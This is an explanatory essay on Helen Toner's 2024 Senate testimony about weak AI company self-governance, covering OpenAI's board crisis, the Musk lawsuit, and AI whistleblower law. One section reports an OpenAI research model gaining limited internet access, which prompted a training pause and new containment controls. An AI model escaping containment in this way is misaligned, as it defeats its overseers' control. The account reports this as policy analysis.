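# Helen Toner's 2024 Senate Testimony on the Limits of AI Company Self-Governance

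## The hearing, the witnesses and OpenAI's nonprofit board

On 17 September 2024, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former director of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, testified before a subcommittee of the United States Senate. She spoke about self-governance in the AI industry, where companies write their own safety rules, apply them and judge whether they have kept them, and no outside body can enforce them. In *Written testimony of Helen Toner* (2024), she told the senators that her time on OpenAI's board had taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line". Internal guardrails are a company's own safety rules, reviews and teams. Toner concluded that policymakers had to step in, and she asked for transparency rules, public money for safety research, outside audits, protection for whistleblowers, more technical staff in government and clearer liability for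 harm.

Others had made similar complaints from outside the industry, but Toner had been one of a handful of people with legal authority over a frontier AI company, meaning one that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models, as Google and Anthropic also do. She had worked on AI policy for eight years, in San Francisco, Beijing and then Washington, where in 2019 she helped found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. She served on OpenAI's board from 2021 to November 2023 while working full-time at CSET. She was never one of OpenAI's engineers, and she relied on other people's accounts for much of what went on among them.

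### A board with a duty to a mission

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit intended to make sure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits everyone. Its Charter, a statement of principles, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Computing power turned out to cost more than donors would give. OpenAI's *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission* says that in 2019 the company expected to need about $10 billion to build AGI.

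OpenAI responded that year by creating a commercial company under the nonprofit's control, which it called a "capped-profit" company (OpenAI, 2019). Investors and employees could earn returns up to a cap, and anything above it went to the nonprofit. The cap for first-round investors was 100 times their investment, so one who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion.

The nonprofit's board controlled the whole organization. Its directors answered to OpenAI's mission, whereas directors of an ordinary company look after the interests of its shareholders. The Charter in force while Toner served included the sentence "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." A fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to act in someone else's interest. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in the company at any one time, and only directors without a stake could vote on matters where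 investors' interests and the mission might conflict, such as payouts. Every investor and employee signed papers accepting that the Charter came first, even if they lost some or all of their money as a result. On paper this was a strong internal safeguard, since most of the people who could dismiss the chief executive had no financial stake in the company.

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023. The board then had six members: Altman; Greg Brockman, the chairman; Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; and three independent directors without equity, who were Toner, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora. On Friday 17 November OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman was leaving because he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered the board's work. The announcement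 included no examples. A long dispute followed over what the phrase referred to, and it reached a courtroom in 2026.

By the Monday, more than 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees were planning to quit in solidarity with Altman (TechRepublic, *Sam Altman Officially Returns to OpenAI as CEO With New Board*). Late on the Tuesday, the company announced an agreement in principle to bring him back (PBS, *Sam Altman reinstated as OpenAI CEO with new board*, 2023), and he formally returned on 29 November (Metz, *Sam Altman is officially reinstated as OpenAI's CEO*, 2023). Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats. D'Angelo kept his, and Larry Summers and Bret Taylor, the new chair, joined him. In messages to staff, Altman and Taylor thanked the departing directors, promised an independent review of the affair and gave Microsoft, OpenAI's main commercial partner, a non-voting observer on the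 board (*Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*).

The directors clearly had the power to make their decision, but it lasted four days. OpenAI has since changed its structure. Under the October 2025 terms described in OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit still appoints the company's directors. It now holds ordinary shares, which were 26% of the total at the time of the change, and investors' returns are no longer capped.

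### The hearing

Ten months after she left the board, Toner testified before the Senate Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was its senior Republican. The two had already drafted a framework for AI legislation. This was their sixth hearing on AI in that Congress, after sessions on rules for AI, principles for regulation, legislation, journalism and election deepfakes. At the third hearing, Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor who sat beside executives from Microsoft and NVIDIA, had already called for more than self-regulation, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*.

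Altman had been a witness at the first hearing, in 2023. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2024) contains the full text of the sixth, which Blumenthal opened by recalling that visit. Altman had told the senators that his worst fear was that AI could do significant harm to the world. In Blumenthal's office he had also promised safeguards and "red teams", people who attack a system to find its faults. Hawley added that the executives who had testified earlier always seemed to have a large financial interest in what they were saying, and that the new witnesses did not have quite the same stake. That is fair about money, but Toner had lost a very public fight with Altman, whose company she was describing, and that is also relevant to weighing her testimony.

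Three other people testified. William Saunders had spent three years at OpenAI on the team that researched how to understand and control AI systems, and had resigned in February 2024. Saunders wrote in *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024) that he left because he had lost faith that the company would by itself "make responsible decisions about AGI". Margaret Mitchell, a computer scientist who had worked at Microsoft and Google, was chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. She had helped invent model cards, short documents describing what a model is for and how well it works for different groups of people. David Evan Harris had worked on election interference and responsible AI at Facebook and its parent company, Meta, from 2018 to 2023, and taught at the University of California, Berkeley. He was the bluntest of the four, calling voluntary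 self-regulation "a myth".

The witnesses' evidence came in several forms, which do not all carry the same weight. Each witness filed written testimony, which Blumenthal entered in the record. A witness can prepare such a text at leisure and add footnotes, as Toner did. Blumenthal then swore the witnesses in, and each gave an opening statement, a short spoken version of the written testimony. They then answered questions in five-minute rounds, also under oath but without a script. Toner's written testimony lists seven companies with AGI as an explicit goal (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and xAI), but aloud she named only the first three. Her sentence about fragile guardrails is in the written testimony but not in her opening statement. She explained it only because Blumenthal read it back to her and asked what she meant.

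Toner could not discuss everything in public. Blumenthal acknowledged this, and Toner told Hawley that she would elaborate as far as she could without breaching her confidentiality obligations. When the senators asked for incidents, she mostly cited ones the press had already reported. She also made clear that she spoke only for herself and not for any organisation, so her testimony did not represent Georgetown or OpenAI.

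### What insiders expect of AI

Toner began by saying that talk of AGI is usually treated as science fiction or marketing in public debate and in Washington, while the leading companies treat AGI as "an entirely serious goal". By AGI she meant AI roughly as smart or capable as a human, a looser definition than the one in OpenAI's Charter. She said many of the people building it thought they could get there in 10 or 20 years, and some in as little as one to three. Many of them also thought success might be catastrophic. At a minimum, she said, they expected the technology to transform society and thought it could do huge harm in the wrong hands. Many chief executives and respected experts also thought it possible, even likely, that humans would be unable to control an AI smarter than themselves. Some of them thought losing control would mean human extinction, while others imagined people gradually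 handing decisions to machines until they had no say over their own future.

Toner offered no survey showing that insiders believe this. She relied on her years of contact with people in the industry and on a footnote of quotations, including an estimate by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, of a 10 to 25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation. OpenAI had said publicly, in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, that AGI would bring "serious risk of misuse, drastic accidents, and societal disruption". Such statements will do little to persuade someone who suspects marketing, because a company can promote its product by calling it dangerously powerful.

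Saunders is harder to dismiss in this way, since he had quit his job over the matter. He thought AGI plausible in as little as three years. Part of his evidence was that OpenAI had announced a model, o1, a few days before the hearing that did better than he had in an international programming competition he had trained for over several years as a schoolboy. Near the end of the session, he put the chance of something catastrophically dangerous within about three years at 10% or more, though he said it would probably take longer. He said many people inside OpenAI talked similarly.

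Toner's argument rests partly on what the companies themselves believe. If the people who run them think they are building something that could get out of control, the public has reason to ask how carefully they are going about it, whether or not their timelines are right. She found the mismatch between their expectations and their caution "jarring". She also argued that human-level AI within a decade or two is a real possibility and calls for preparation now. But she wrote, "I do not know how long we have to prepare", and she did not know how hard such systems would be to control. When Hawley asked whether OpenAI was doing enough to protect the public, she answered that it depended entirely on how fast the company's research progressed. She had serious concerns if its most aggressive predictions were right, and was "somewhat less concerned" if they were wrong.

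Blumenthal closed the hearing by inviting the witnesses to guess when AI would be as smart as people. Mitchell replied that she did not know what human-level intelligence in an AI system would mean. A system can do well at many tasks that matter to people, but she thought it a mistake to lump those tasks together and call the result human-like. She added that the pursuit of AGI "might be inherently problematic". Developers who build a model for a particular task know what it is supposed to do, can test its inputs and outputs rigorously, and can keep it within the setting where it helps. All of this is much harder with a machine meant to do everything.

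Toner had already responded in writing to Mitchell's worry about what the term means. She agreed that experts contest it but thought Congress could do without a perfect definition, because billions of dollars and thousands of very able people were going into machines that do more and more of what only humans used to do. That answer seems right, but it doesn't address Mitchell's other point, that general-purpose systems may be the wrong thing to build. Toner took the companies' goal as given and asked how to govern their pursuit of it.

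Harris thought that the senators could leave the question open. He had spent his career on bias, deepfakes and elections, and through a Berkeley colleague, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, he had ended up at conferences full of researchers who worried about AI wiping out humanity. As a sociologist, he found it hard to decide whether they were right, but he and they wanted nearly the same policies: liability, licensing, registration, and provenance, which means marking content so that people can tell whether an AI made it. Blumenthal agreed with him that the date should not matter much. This argument is a good reason to start regulating, but it is less useful for deciding how far to go, because a legislator who expects AGI in three years has more reason to want strong powers soon than one who expects it in thirty. Toner's own text reflects this, since besides her six measures she wanted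 Congress to prepare oversight that it could step up quickly if the technology moved quickly.

Leach's *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) makes a more sweeping criticism. She sorted short passages of testimony from all six hearings, which covered 21 witnesses and 15 hours, into themes to find which ideas about AI the industry's representatives and the senators shared. She found that both groups believed AI would bring enormous benefits and was inevitable. They also shared what she calls AI nationalism, the idea that American companies are building technology that carries American values and that Washington should therefore regulate it lightly. Qualifications tended to be lost as claims were repeated. Altman had said that his systems could not yet help to cure cancer, but at the next hearing Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses".

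Leach quotes nobody from the sixth hearing, so her study is more informative about the setting of Toner's testimony than about its content. Toner spent a sentence or two on the benefits of AI, and she disputed the claim that competition with China rules out regulation. The charge of inevitability fits her better, since none of her six measures would stop anyone from building AGI, and she told the senators that they would "in no way impede further innovation". Leach complained that senators at the earlier hearings feared grave harm but still would not consider slowing the technology down, and a reader who agrees will find Toner's measures timid.

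Leach also objects that these shared beliefs rest on speculation about what AI will do, and she holds that the models copy existing work and do not learn. Later progress has weakened that last view. As of December 2026, AI agents often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The shortest AGI estimates that Toner reported, counted from the hearing, fall between September 2025 and September 2027. They no longer look eccentric, though whether anyone has built AGI still depends on the definition used.

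## Why Toner said company safeguards give way to commercial pressure

Toner's explanation starts with the lack of any agreed scientific way to tell how fast the industry is approaching AGI, compare the abilities of two models, or work out what risks a model poses. Experts disagree wildly about what to expect, and there is no neutral way to settle who is right. She thought the science of managing the risks was just as immature. Companies deal with problems as they turn up, for example by using reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, to make chatbots less likely to say things they shouldn't. She called such methods "bandaids" that are unlikely to hold as the systems get smarter. Some researchers are working on better techniques, but with far fewer resources than the people making AI more capable.

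A company in this position has no clear test that a new model must pass before release, but has strong reasons to release it soon. Advanced AI needs data centres with hundreds of thousands of chips, which cost billions of dollars, perhaps hundreds of billions, so companies have to keep investors interested. They also compete for customers and for sought-after researchers, who, according to Toner, only join a company that looks like the most exciting place to work. She concluded that in some companies the launch date determines how much safety work people can cram in beforehand, and added, "Imagine if rocket launches were planned the same way." She thought companies should instead set a safety standard and launch a model once it meets it.

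That comparison is slightly too favorable to rocketry. NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 after a contractor's engineers had recommended waiting for warmer weather, and all seven astronauts died. Managers under pressure may overrule engineers even when the engineers can name a limit. Because it also matters who has the final say, better measurement alone would probably not solve the problem Toner described.

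### The incidents Toner cited

When Blumenthal asked what lay behind her sentence about fragile guardrails, Toner began with the Deployment Safety Board, which OpenAI and Microsoft had set up to approve releases of products built on OpenAI's models. She thought the board was a great idea. But according to Hendrix's transcript, she said that early in the process, while planning a very big launch, Microsoft released GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced language model, to tens of thousands of users in India without the board's approval. Senator Warren and Representative Trahan, who wrote to Altman about OpenAI's safety record in 2024, dated this test to 2022. It ran inside a new version of Microsoft's search engine, Bing, before GPT-4 was public. Microsoft at first denied the test but reversed itself after a former OpenAI employee came forward.

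Toner was a director at the time of the release. She told Hawley it was one of the things she had in mind when she said, earlier in 2024, that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. But she pointed to public reporting for the details of the release, and she did not tell the senators what Altman had said to the directors.

Madhyamam, an Indian news outlet, later gave more details in its summary of an investigation based on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test, but Microsoft went ahead anyway. McCauley heard about it informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it, and the researcher Jacob Hilton said the incident was "kind of completely ignored". However, according to the same account, OpenAI's leadership did not know about the release at the time, so Altman's silence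 may have an innocent explanation. It was also Microsoft that broke the rule. The incident is therefore good evidence that the safety body could not make a powerful commercial partner wait, but weaker evidence about how OpenAI's own managers treated safety.

Toner's next example dates from May 2024, six months after she had left the board, and she relied entirely on public reports for it. OpenAI launched GPT-4o, the model behind a new voice assistant, the day before a Google event that OpenAI knew might upstage the launch. Employees later raised concerns that they could not fully carry out the safety commitments the company had made in advance. Okemwa, a technology journalist at Windows Central, reported that invitations to the launch party went out before testing had begun. If that is right, it is a clear case of the launch date taking priority over testing. OpenAI told *The Washington Post*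 in July 2024 that it had not cut corners on safety, though it accepted that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

In her answer to Hawley, Toner also cited OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for testing models for severe risks and deciding what safeguards they need. She praised the idea but worried about how much influence the preparedness team would keep, because the press had reported that OpenAI had moved Aleksander Madry, the respected expert who ran it, to another role. This is her weakest example, since a company can reassign a manager for many reasons and she did not claim to know OpenAI's.

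### Who decides how much testing is enough

Hawley then asked Toner whether Altman had been accurate when he told the subcommittee in 2023 that, before releasing any new system, OpenAI tests it extensively, brings in outside experts for detailed reviews, improves its behaviour and sets up monitoring. In Hendrix's transcript Toner, who had voted to dismiss Altman, conceded that it is possible to characterise the company's activities accurately that way. She did not accuse OpenAI of inventing its safety work, but asked "how much is enough?", who decides, and with what incentives.

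Toner explained that once a company puts a commitment into words, someone has to make many small decisions about what those words require, such as who sees which information and when. A safety team may join a project at the start, when it can still influence the design, or it may receive a nearly finished product a couple of weeks before the deadline and be asked to make it as good as possible. A company could honestly describe either as testing. Toner said she was describing the industry, not any specific incident at OpenAI.

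Saunders had seen something like this himself. He told the senators that OpenAI would start promising customers a shipping date, and that people would work out how much safety work to do afterwards, subject to office politics. The company was also reluctant to adopt security measures that would slow its researchers, because it wanted to maintain "research velocity". In his written testimony, Saunders described long periods when he or hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed the access controls and stolen the company's most advanced systems, including GPT-4. He is a better witness to the company's daily practice than Toner, who saw it as a board member.

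Blumenthal asked whether pay and promotion rewarded safety. Harris said that when he joined Facebook's civic integrity team, early in his time at the company, an acquaintance told him he never joined such teams. The best they could hope for was that nothing happened, which would leave him nothing to put in a performance review. Harris had also heard of people having to show that their work had reduced the number of public relations emergencies, which is hard to prove. Mitchell agreed that people don't get promoted for preventing bad headlines. She said people who work on safety and ethics therefore rise more slowly and are less likely to become the leaders who set a company's norms. Her colleagues at Google got credit for launching things, so she used model cards to turn documentation into something they could launch.

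This evidence shows how a company can compromise safety without anyone deciding to, even if its chief executive cares a great deal about it. Competition between companies makes this worse. Harris said that in 2018 Facebook deliberately reduced the number of viral videos its users saw, and TikTok supplied them instead. Facebook and Instagram were now trying to win users back with essentially the same videos.

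Toner reported that people at several companies had said something like "please help us slow down". They wanted outside rules they could point to when under commercial pressure to hurry. She did not name these people, so nobody can check how common the view was. But it makes sense given Harris's example, since a law that binds every competitor removes much of the disadvantage of waiting. All four witnesses had left the companies they criticised. People who leave in frustration have probably seen safety overridden more often than those who stay, and no current executive was there to answer them.

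### The Economist exchange and the WilmerHale review

In May 2024, Toner and McCauley argued in *The Economist* that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". They wrote that they had joined the board cautiously optimistic about OpenAI's structure, but that Altman's behaviour had undermined the board's oversight of key decisions and internal safety protocols. They also said senior leaders had privately told them that he cultivated a culture of lying. OpenAI's directors disputed much of this before Toner testified. Toner and McCauley wanted governments to regulate AI, but warned that badly designed rules could burden small companies and hold back competition.

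Taylor and Summers, from the new board, replied in the same magazine a few days later. They rejected the former directors' account and said that in six months of almost daily contact they had found Altman highly forthcoming. They relied mainly on a review by the law firm WilmerHale, whose lawyers had interviewed dozens of people, including Toner and McCauley, and read more than 30,000 documents.

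OpenAI had published a summary of that review in March 2024. WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion in dismissing Altman, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". The lawyers attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. They also criticised the directors for acting hastily, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond.

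The finding about safety limits what Toner can conclude from November 2023. The board did not dismiss Altman to stop a dangerous product, so the episode is not a simple case of commercial pressure overriding a safety rule. But the finding does not contradict her complaint that directors could not oversee safety if they could not rely on what the chief executive told them. The review also has limits. OpenAI released a summary, not the full findings, and the committee that oversaw the work consisted of Taylor and Summers, who got their board seats through the deal that brought Altman back. Toner and McCauley were defending a decision that had led to the loss of their own seats.

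### The testimony in Musk's lawsuit

Many of the same people later gave evidence in a trial that opened in Oakland, California, in April 2026. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started a competitor, xAI, had sued in 2024. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) describes his claim that OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft had betrayed the nonprofit's mission.

Jurors watched a video of Toner's deposition, her sworn pretrial testimony. According to the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, she said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media and that she was used to the board not hearing about things. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that former directors blamed a "pattern of behavior" by Altman, who they believed had been dishonest with the board and resisted its oversight. Taylor and Summers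 had addressed the ChatGPT complaint in their 2024 reply, saying that OpenAI released it as a research project, using a model that had been available for more than eight months. That is a fair answer to the charge that the launch was reckless, but it does not explain how directors could have judged a release they had not heard about.

McCauley gave similar testimony in her deposition. Piedmont Exedra, a local news site that covered the trial, quotes her as saying "we had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Rosie Campbell, who had worked on a team preparing for the risks of AGI, testified that OpenAI became less focused on research and more on products while she was there. Late in 2024 the company told her it was dissolving her team, and she left.

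The testimony closest to Toner's argument came from Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. According to Harrison Dupré's *Under Threat of Perjury* (2026), Murati said Altman had told her that the legal department had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board. Asked whether he had been telling the truth, she answered "no". Murati now runs another AI company, so she is not a disinterested witness, but she was a senior executive describing a conversation she had taken part in. The incident also happened inside OpenAI, whereas in India Microsoft bypassed the process.

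Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, put a similar allegation to David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side was paying as an expert on nonprofits. Molo asked him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it needed none. According to Piedmont Exedra, Schizer answered that no board could accept this, even if the model turned out to be safe. That seems right, and it applies to the India release as well, because a review that people can skip whenever they feel confident will not help when they are wrong.

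The defence disputed the wider charge that money had displaced the mission. Campbell agreed under cross-examination that commercial AI products need huge amounts of computing power, which Microsoft's deals supplied, although she did not think the mission necessarily required it. Microsoft's lawyer pointed out that the nonprofit's stake in the company was worth an estimated $200 billion, and asked Schizer what part of its mission it could not afford to pursue. Schizer answered only that the nonprofit could have had more. Axios reports that Altman testified that Musk had wanted to control OpenAI and profit from it. When Molo asked Altman whether he was completely trustworthy, he said, "I believe so." He acknowledged that he had heard people call him deceptive.

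The jury sided with OpenAI and Altman in May 2026. *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) puts the failed claim at $150 billion, and KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) adds that Musk said he would appeal. The verdict has little bearing on Toner's argument, because the jury did not have to decide whether Altman had been candid with his directors or whether OpenAI's safety reviews were good enough. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, had warned the lawyers to stick to the alleged betrayal of the nonprofit's purpose and leave wider worries about AI aside. "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," she told them, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

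### OpenAI's pauses and its shelved model

Later in 2026 OpenAI held back its own models on safety grounds, which one would not expect from Toner's argument. The company reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It had already announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning in August. OpenAI now runs its frontier training without a live internet connection and can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. It also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

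Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. This is the best evidence against Toner's argument, because OpenAI put the test result ahead of a planned release. It suggests that the company's safety testers now have more power than those who worked on GPT-4o seem to have had.

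OpenAI's September pause is consistent with Toner's testimony, because she said that internal safeguards are fragile, which allows for their holding some of the time. OpenAI wrote the standard, ran the tests and decided what the results meant, so an outsider cannot tell whether other models fell short and were released anyway. The pause also followed a containment failure, and stopping after an accident is easier to justify to investors than stopping before one. Shelving the model did not keep OpenAI out of the market for long, as it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

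It is harder to tell how much outside pressure influenced the pauses. OpenAI made these decisions amid intense public attention to AI safety, and in the same month that AI executives signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Legal pressure has grown since. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026) quotes his claim that the company "endangered the public", and The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that he accused it of putting "growth and speed ahead of safety". OpenAI can contest these allegations in court, and the suit came too late to have caused the pauses. But a company that can expect lawsuits over a bad release has a financial reason to be careful, and Toner's argument is about cases where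 caution conflicts with profit. A better test would be a model that fails OpenAI's standards just as a competitor is about to launch, when public attention is low.

Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI systems from human feedback, joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in 2026. He is better placed than Toner was to judge whether a safety test is any good, but he too will depend on the company's managers to tell the board about the test before launch.

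## Why existing law leaves AI whistleblowers exposed

When managers keep a problem from a company's directors, an employee may be the only person who can report it. In a single bullet point of her written testimony, Toner asked for "clear legal channels" for such employees to raise safety concerns that existing whistleblower law does not cover. She gave her reasons only when Blumenthal invited the witnesses to say more about the subject.

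Whistleblower law bars employers from punishing workers who report certain kinds of wrongdoing, which in most cases must be illegal. In Hendrix's transcript, Toner points out that technology is so lightly regulated that many worrying practices break no law, which makes it very unclear whether the existing protections apply. Employees do not want to guess whether a problem is financial enough for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets. She says the need for protection "goes hand in hand with the lack of other rules". Blumenthal agrees that a company may fail to develop safety features, and so cause harm, without breaking the law.

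Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already made this argument in a June 2024 open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Saunders signed the letter and attached it to his testimony.

### A release without a safety review

Suppose an engineer learns that her company has released a model without the safety review its own policy requires, much as Microsoft did in India. In September 2024, she would have struggled to name a law the company had broken, because no federal law required the review.

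Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, describe a worse case. A company's tests show that its new model can be manipulated into planning and carrying out devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure from competitors, the company adds safeguards that its own staff think are easy to get around, releases the model and publicly misstates the test results. Bullock and Arnold think a prosecutor might win a conviction after a disaster, because some American criminal laws are very broad. But the employee has to decide whether to report the company before any disaster, when it is highly uncertain whether it has broken the law. The engineer who knows only about a skipped review has even less evidence that the company did anything illegal.

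Securities law might help her if the company had misled its investors. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of publicly traded companies who report fraud against shareholders, but OpenAI was a private company in 2024. It is also illegal for private companies to deceive investors, so she might have had something to report to the SEC if her company had told investors that every model passed a review. But an engineer is unlikely to know what investors were told, so she would be making the same guess that Toner described.

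US federal employees can already report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety without pointing to a broken law, and railroad workers can do the same for hazardous conditions. But most states protect only reports of legal violations, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), which names New York as the exception. California's general whistleblower law, which Bullock and Arnold consider the most important one for staff at frontier AI companies, has the same limit.

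The engineer would also need someone to tell. Saunders told the senators it was very unclear which parts of the government had the expertise to understand a particular problem and the power to act on it. Mitchell had to work out for herself when an employee may blow the whistle and when doing so would breach a non-disclosure agreement. She wanted an agency that people could call with a hypothetical question. Without one, she said, "it's you and you alone" against a rich company's lawyers, and you may lose the salary that would have paid for your own. Whistleblower Network News' *Need for Whistleblower Protections in Artificial Intelligence Industry* (2024) also quotes her written request for more resources to help workers disclose risky projects responsibly.

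Finally, the engineer has probably signed a confidentiality contract that covers the internal messages and test records she would need as proof. Bullock and Arnold think a court might refuse to enforce such a contract against a genuine whistleblower. But the threat of a lawsuit can keep people quiet even if the company would lose.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

When Saunders resigned from OpenAI, he found that the company gave all departing employees a non-disparagement agreement, which forbade them to criticise the company. Employees who refused to sign would lose all their equity, and those who signed could not tell anyone that they had. Bullock and Arnold add that the ban had no end date and applied even to criticism based on public facts, so it went far beyond protecting trade secrets. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in 2024, refused to sign. According to Sayidali and colleagues,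 he risked losing nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned.

After the press reported on the contracts in May 2024, OpenAI apologised and promised not to enforce the provisions, so the immediate threat had eased by the time Saunders testified that September. But the promise did not change the law, as Bullock and Arnold point out, and any other AI company could still ask its staff to sign something similar. OpenAI also made the promise only after a public scandal, so it offers little reassurance to employees whose complaints get no press coverage.

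Saunders told the senators that the law should protect people who report a suspected risk to society, whether or not they suspect a crime, and that the government should set up contact points for them.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would do much of what Saunders asked. Chuck Grassley, a Republican from Iowa, introduced it on 15 May 2025 with five other senators from both parties. Three of them, Hawley, Marsha Blackburn and Amy Klobuchar, had questioned witnesses at Toner's hearing.

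The bill protects people who report an "AI violation", which it defines as either a breach of federal law connected with AI or a company's "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. The second part of the definition fills the gap Toner described. The bill also covers reports of security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI systems. Saunders's complaint about OpenAI's access controls would fit that description well.

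Current and former employees and independent contractors qualify for protection if they reasonably believe that what they report is true. They may report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General, any member of Congress, or a supervisor or colleague with the power to act. Anyone who suffers retaliation can complain to the Secretary of Labor, and can sue in federal court if the Secretary has not issued a final decision within 180 days. Those who win get their job back, twice their lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. No contract can waive these rights or force the employee into arbitration first.

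The engineer in the example might still have no protection, because a skipped review is not itself a danger. She would need to reasonably believe that the model posed a substantial and specific danger, and the review was supposed to establish whether it did.

Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, also object to the words "failure to appropriately respond". The whistleblower would have to show both that a danger existed and that the company handled it badly, and the company could defend itself by pointing to almost any response, however cosmetic. They want Congress to delete the phrase. That seems right, because the law for federal employees works without it and courts have interpreted that law for three decades. But the deletion would not help an engineer who cannot tell whether there is a danger, and a law that required the review would help her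 more.

Gitau and colleagues, who support the bill and work for two organisations that want stronger protection for AI whistleblowers, list many gaps in it. The bill does not mention equity, although engineers at Anthropic report median pay of about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity. It is unsettled whether courts would count shares that an employee has not yet fully earned as pay. The bill also does nothing for foreign staff whose right to stay in the country depends on their employer.

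Another gap affects outside evaluators, who test models before release and may see a developer misreport the results. Many have no employment contract with the developer, so the bill would not protect them against the developer. Congress closed a similar gap in Sarbanes-Oxley in 2010, after the Labor Department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under that law, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary of a public company.

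It is also hard to prove why a company fired someone. Sayidali and colleagues describe an OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and gave another reason, which she denies. Under the bill, an employee would need to show only that the report contributed to the dismissal. Gitau and colleagues would go further and presume retaliation whenever a company acts against someone within 90 days of a report, unless the company can prove otherwise.

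Bullock and Arnold wrote in 2025 that the bill was as likely to pass as any AI measure they had seen, because it had bipartisan support and little industry opposition. It went to the Senate's health and labour committee and had still not become law in August 2026, when Sayidali and colleagues urged Congress to strengthen it. In June 2026, Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democratic co-sponsor, offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a much broader draft AI law from Rep. Obernolte's office, also has a section on retaliation against whistleblowers.

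Other AI bills were also moving slowly. Eleven had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). In mid-November, Democrats were still trying to remove an unrelated measure on Israel from the defence bill (Ioanes, 2026, *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill*).

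### California and the European Union

California acted sooner with SB 53, a frontier AI law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in 2025, but its whistleblower protections are narrow. They cover employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who finds a problem may not qualify. The danger must also be catastrophic, which according to Sayidali and colleagues means more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. They prefer the federal bill's standard of a "substantial and specific" danger, because courts have never interpreted that phrase to require a catastrophe.

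SB 53 may also help the engineer by requiring large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. A company that skips a review it has promised may now be breaking state law, and California's general whistleblower law should then protect an employee who reports it. Gitau and colleagues complain that the federal bill would protect that employee only if the report also concerned a breach of federal law or a serious danger. Toner's remark about the lack of other rules also implies that each new safety rule gives ordinary whistleblower law more to cover.

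The European Union has done more to give whistleblowers somewhere to report. Its AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act for general-purpose models, runs what Gitau and colleagues, two of whom advised on it, call the world's first whistleblowing channel specialised in AI. The channel takes reports of suspected breaches of the AI Act, so whistleblowers must still suspect that a rule has been broken.

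### Safety reports and company secrets

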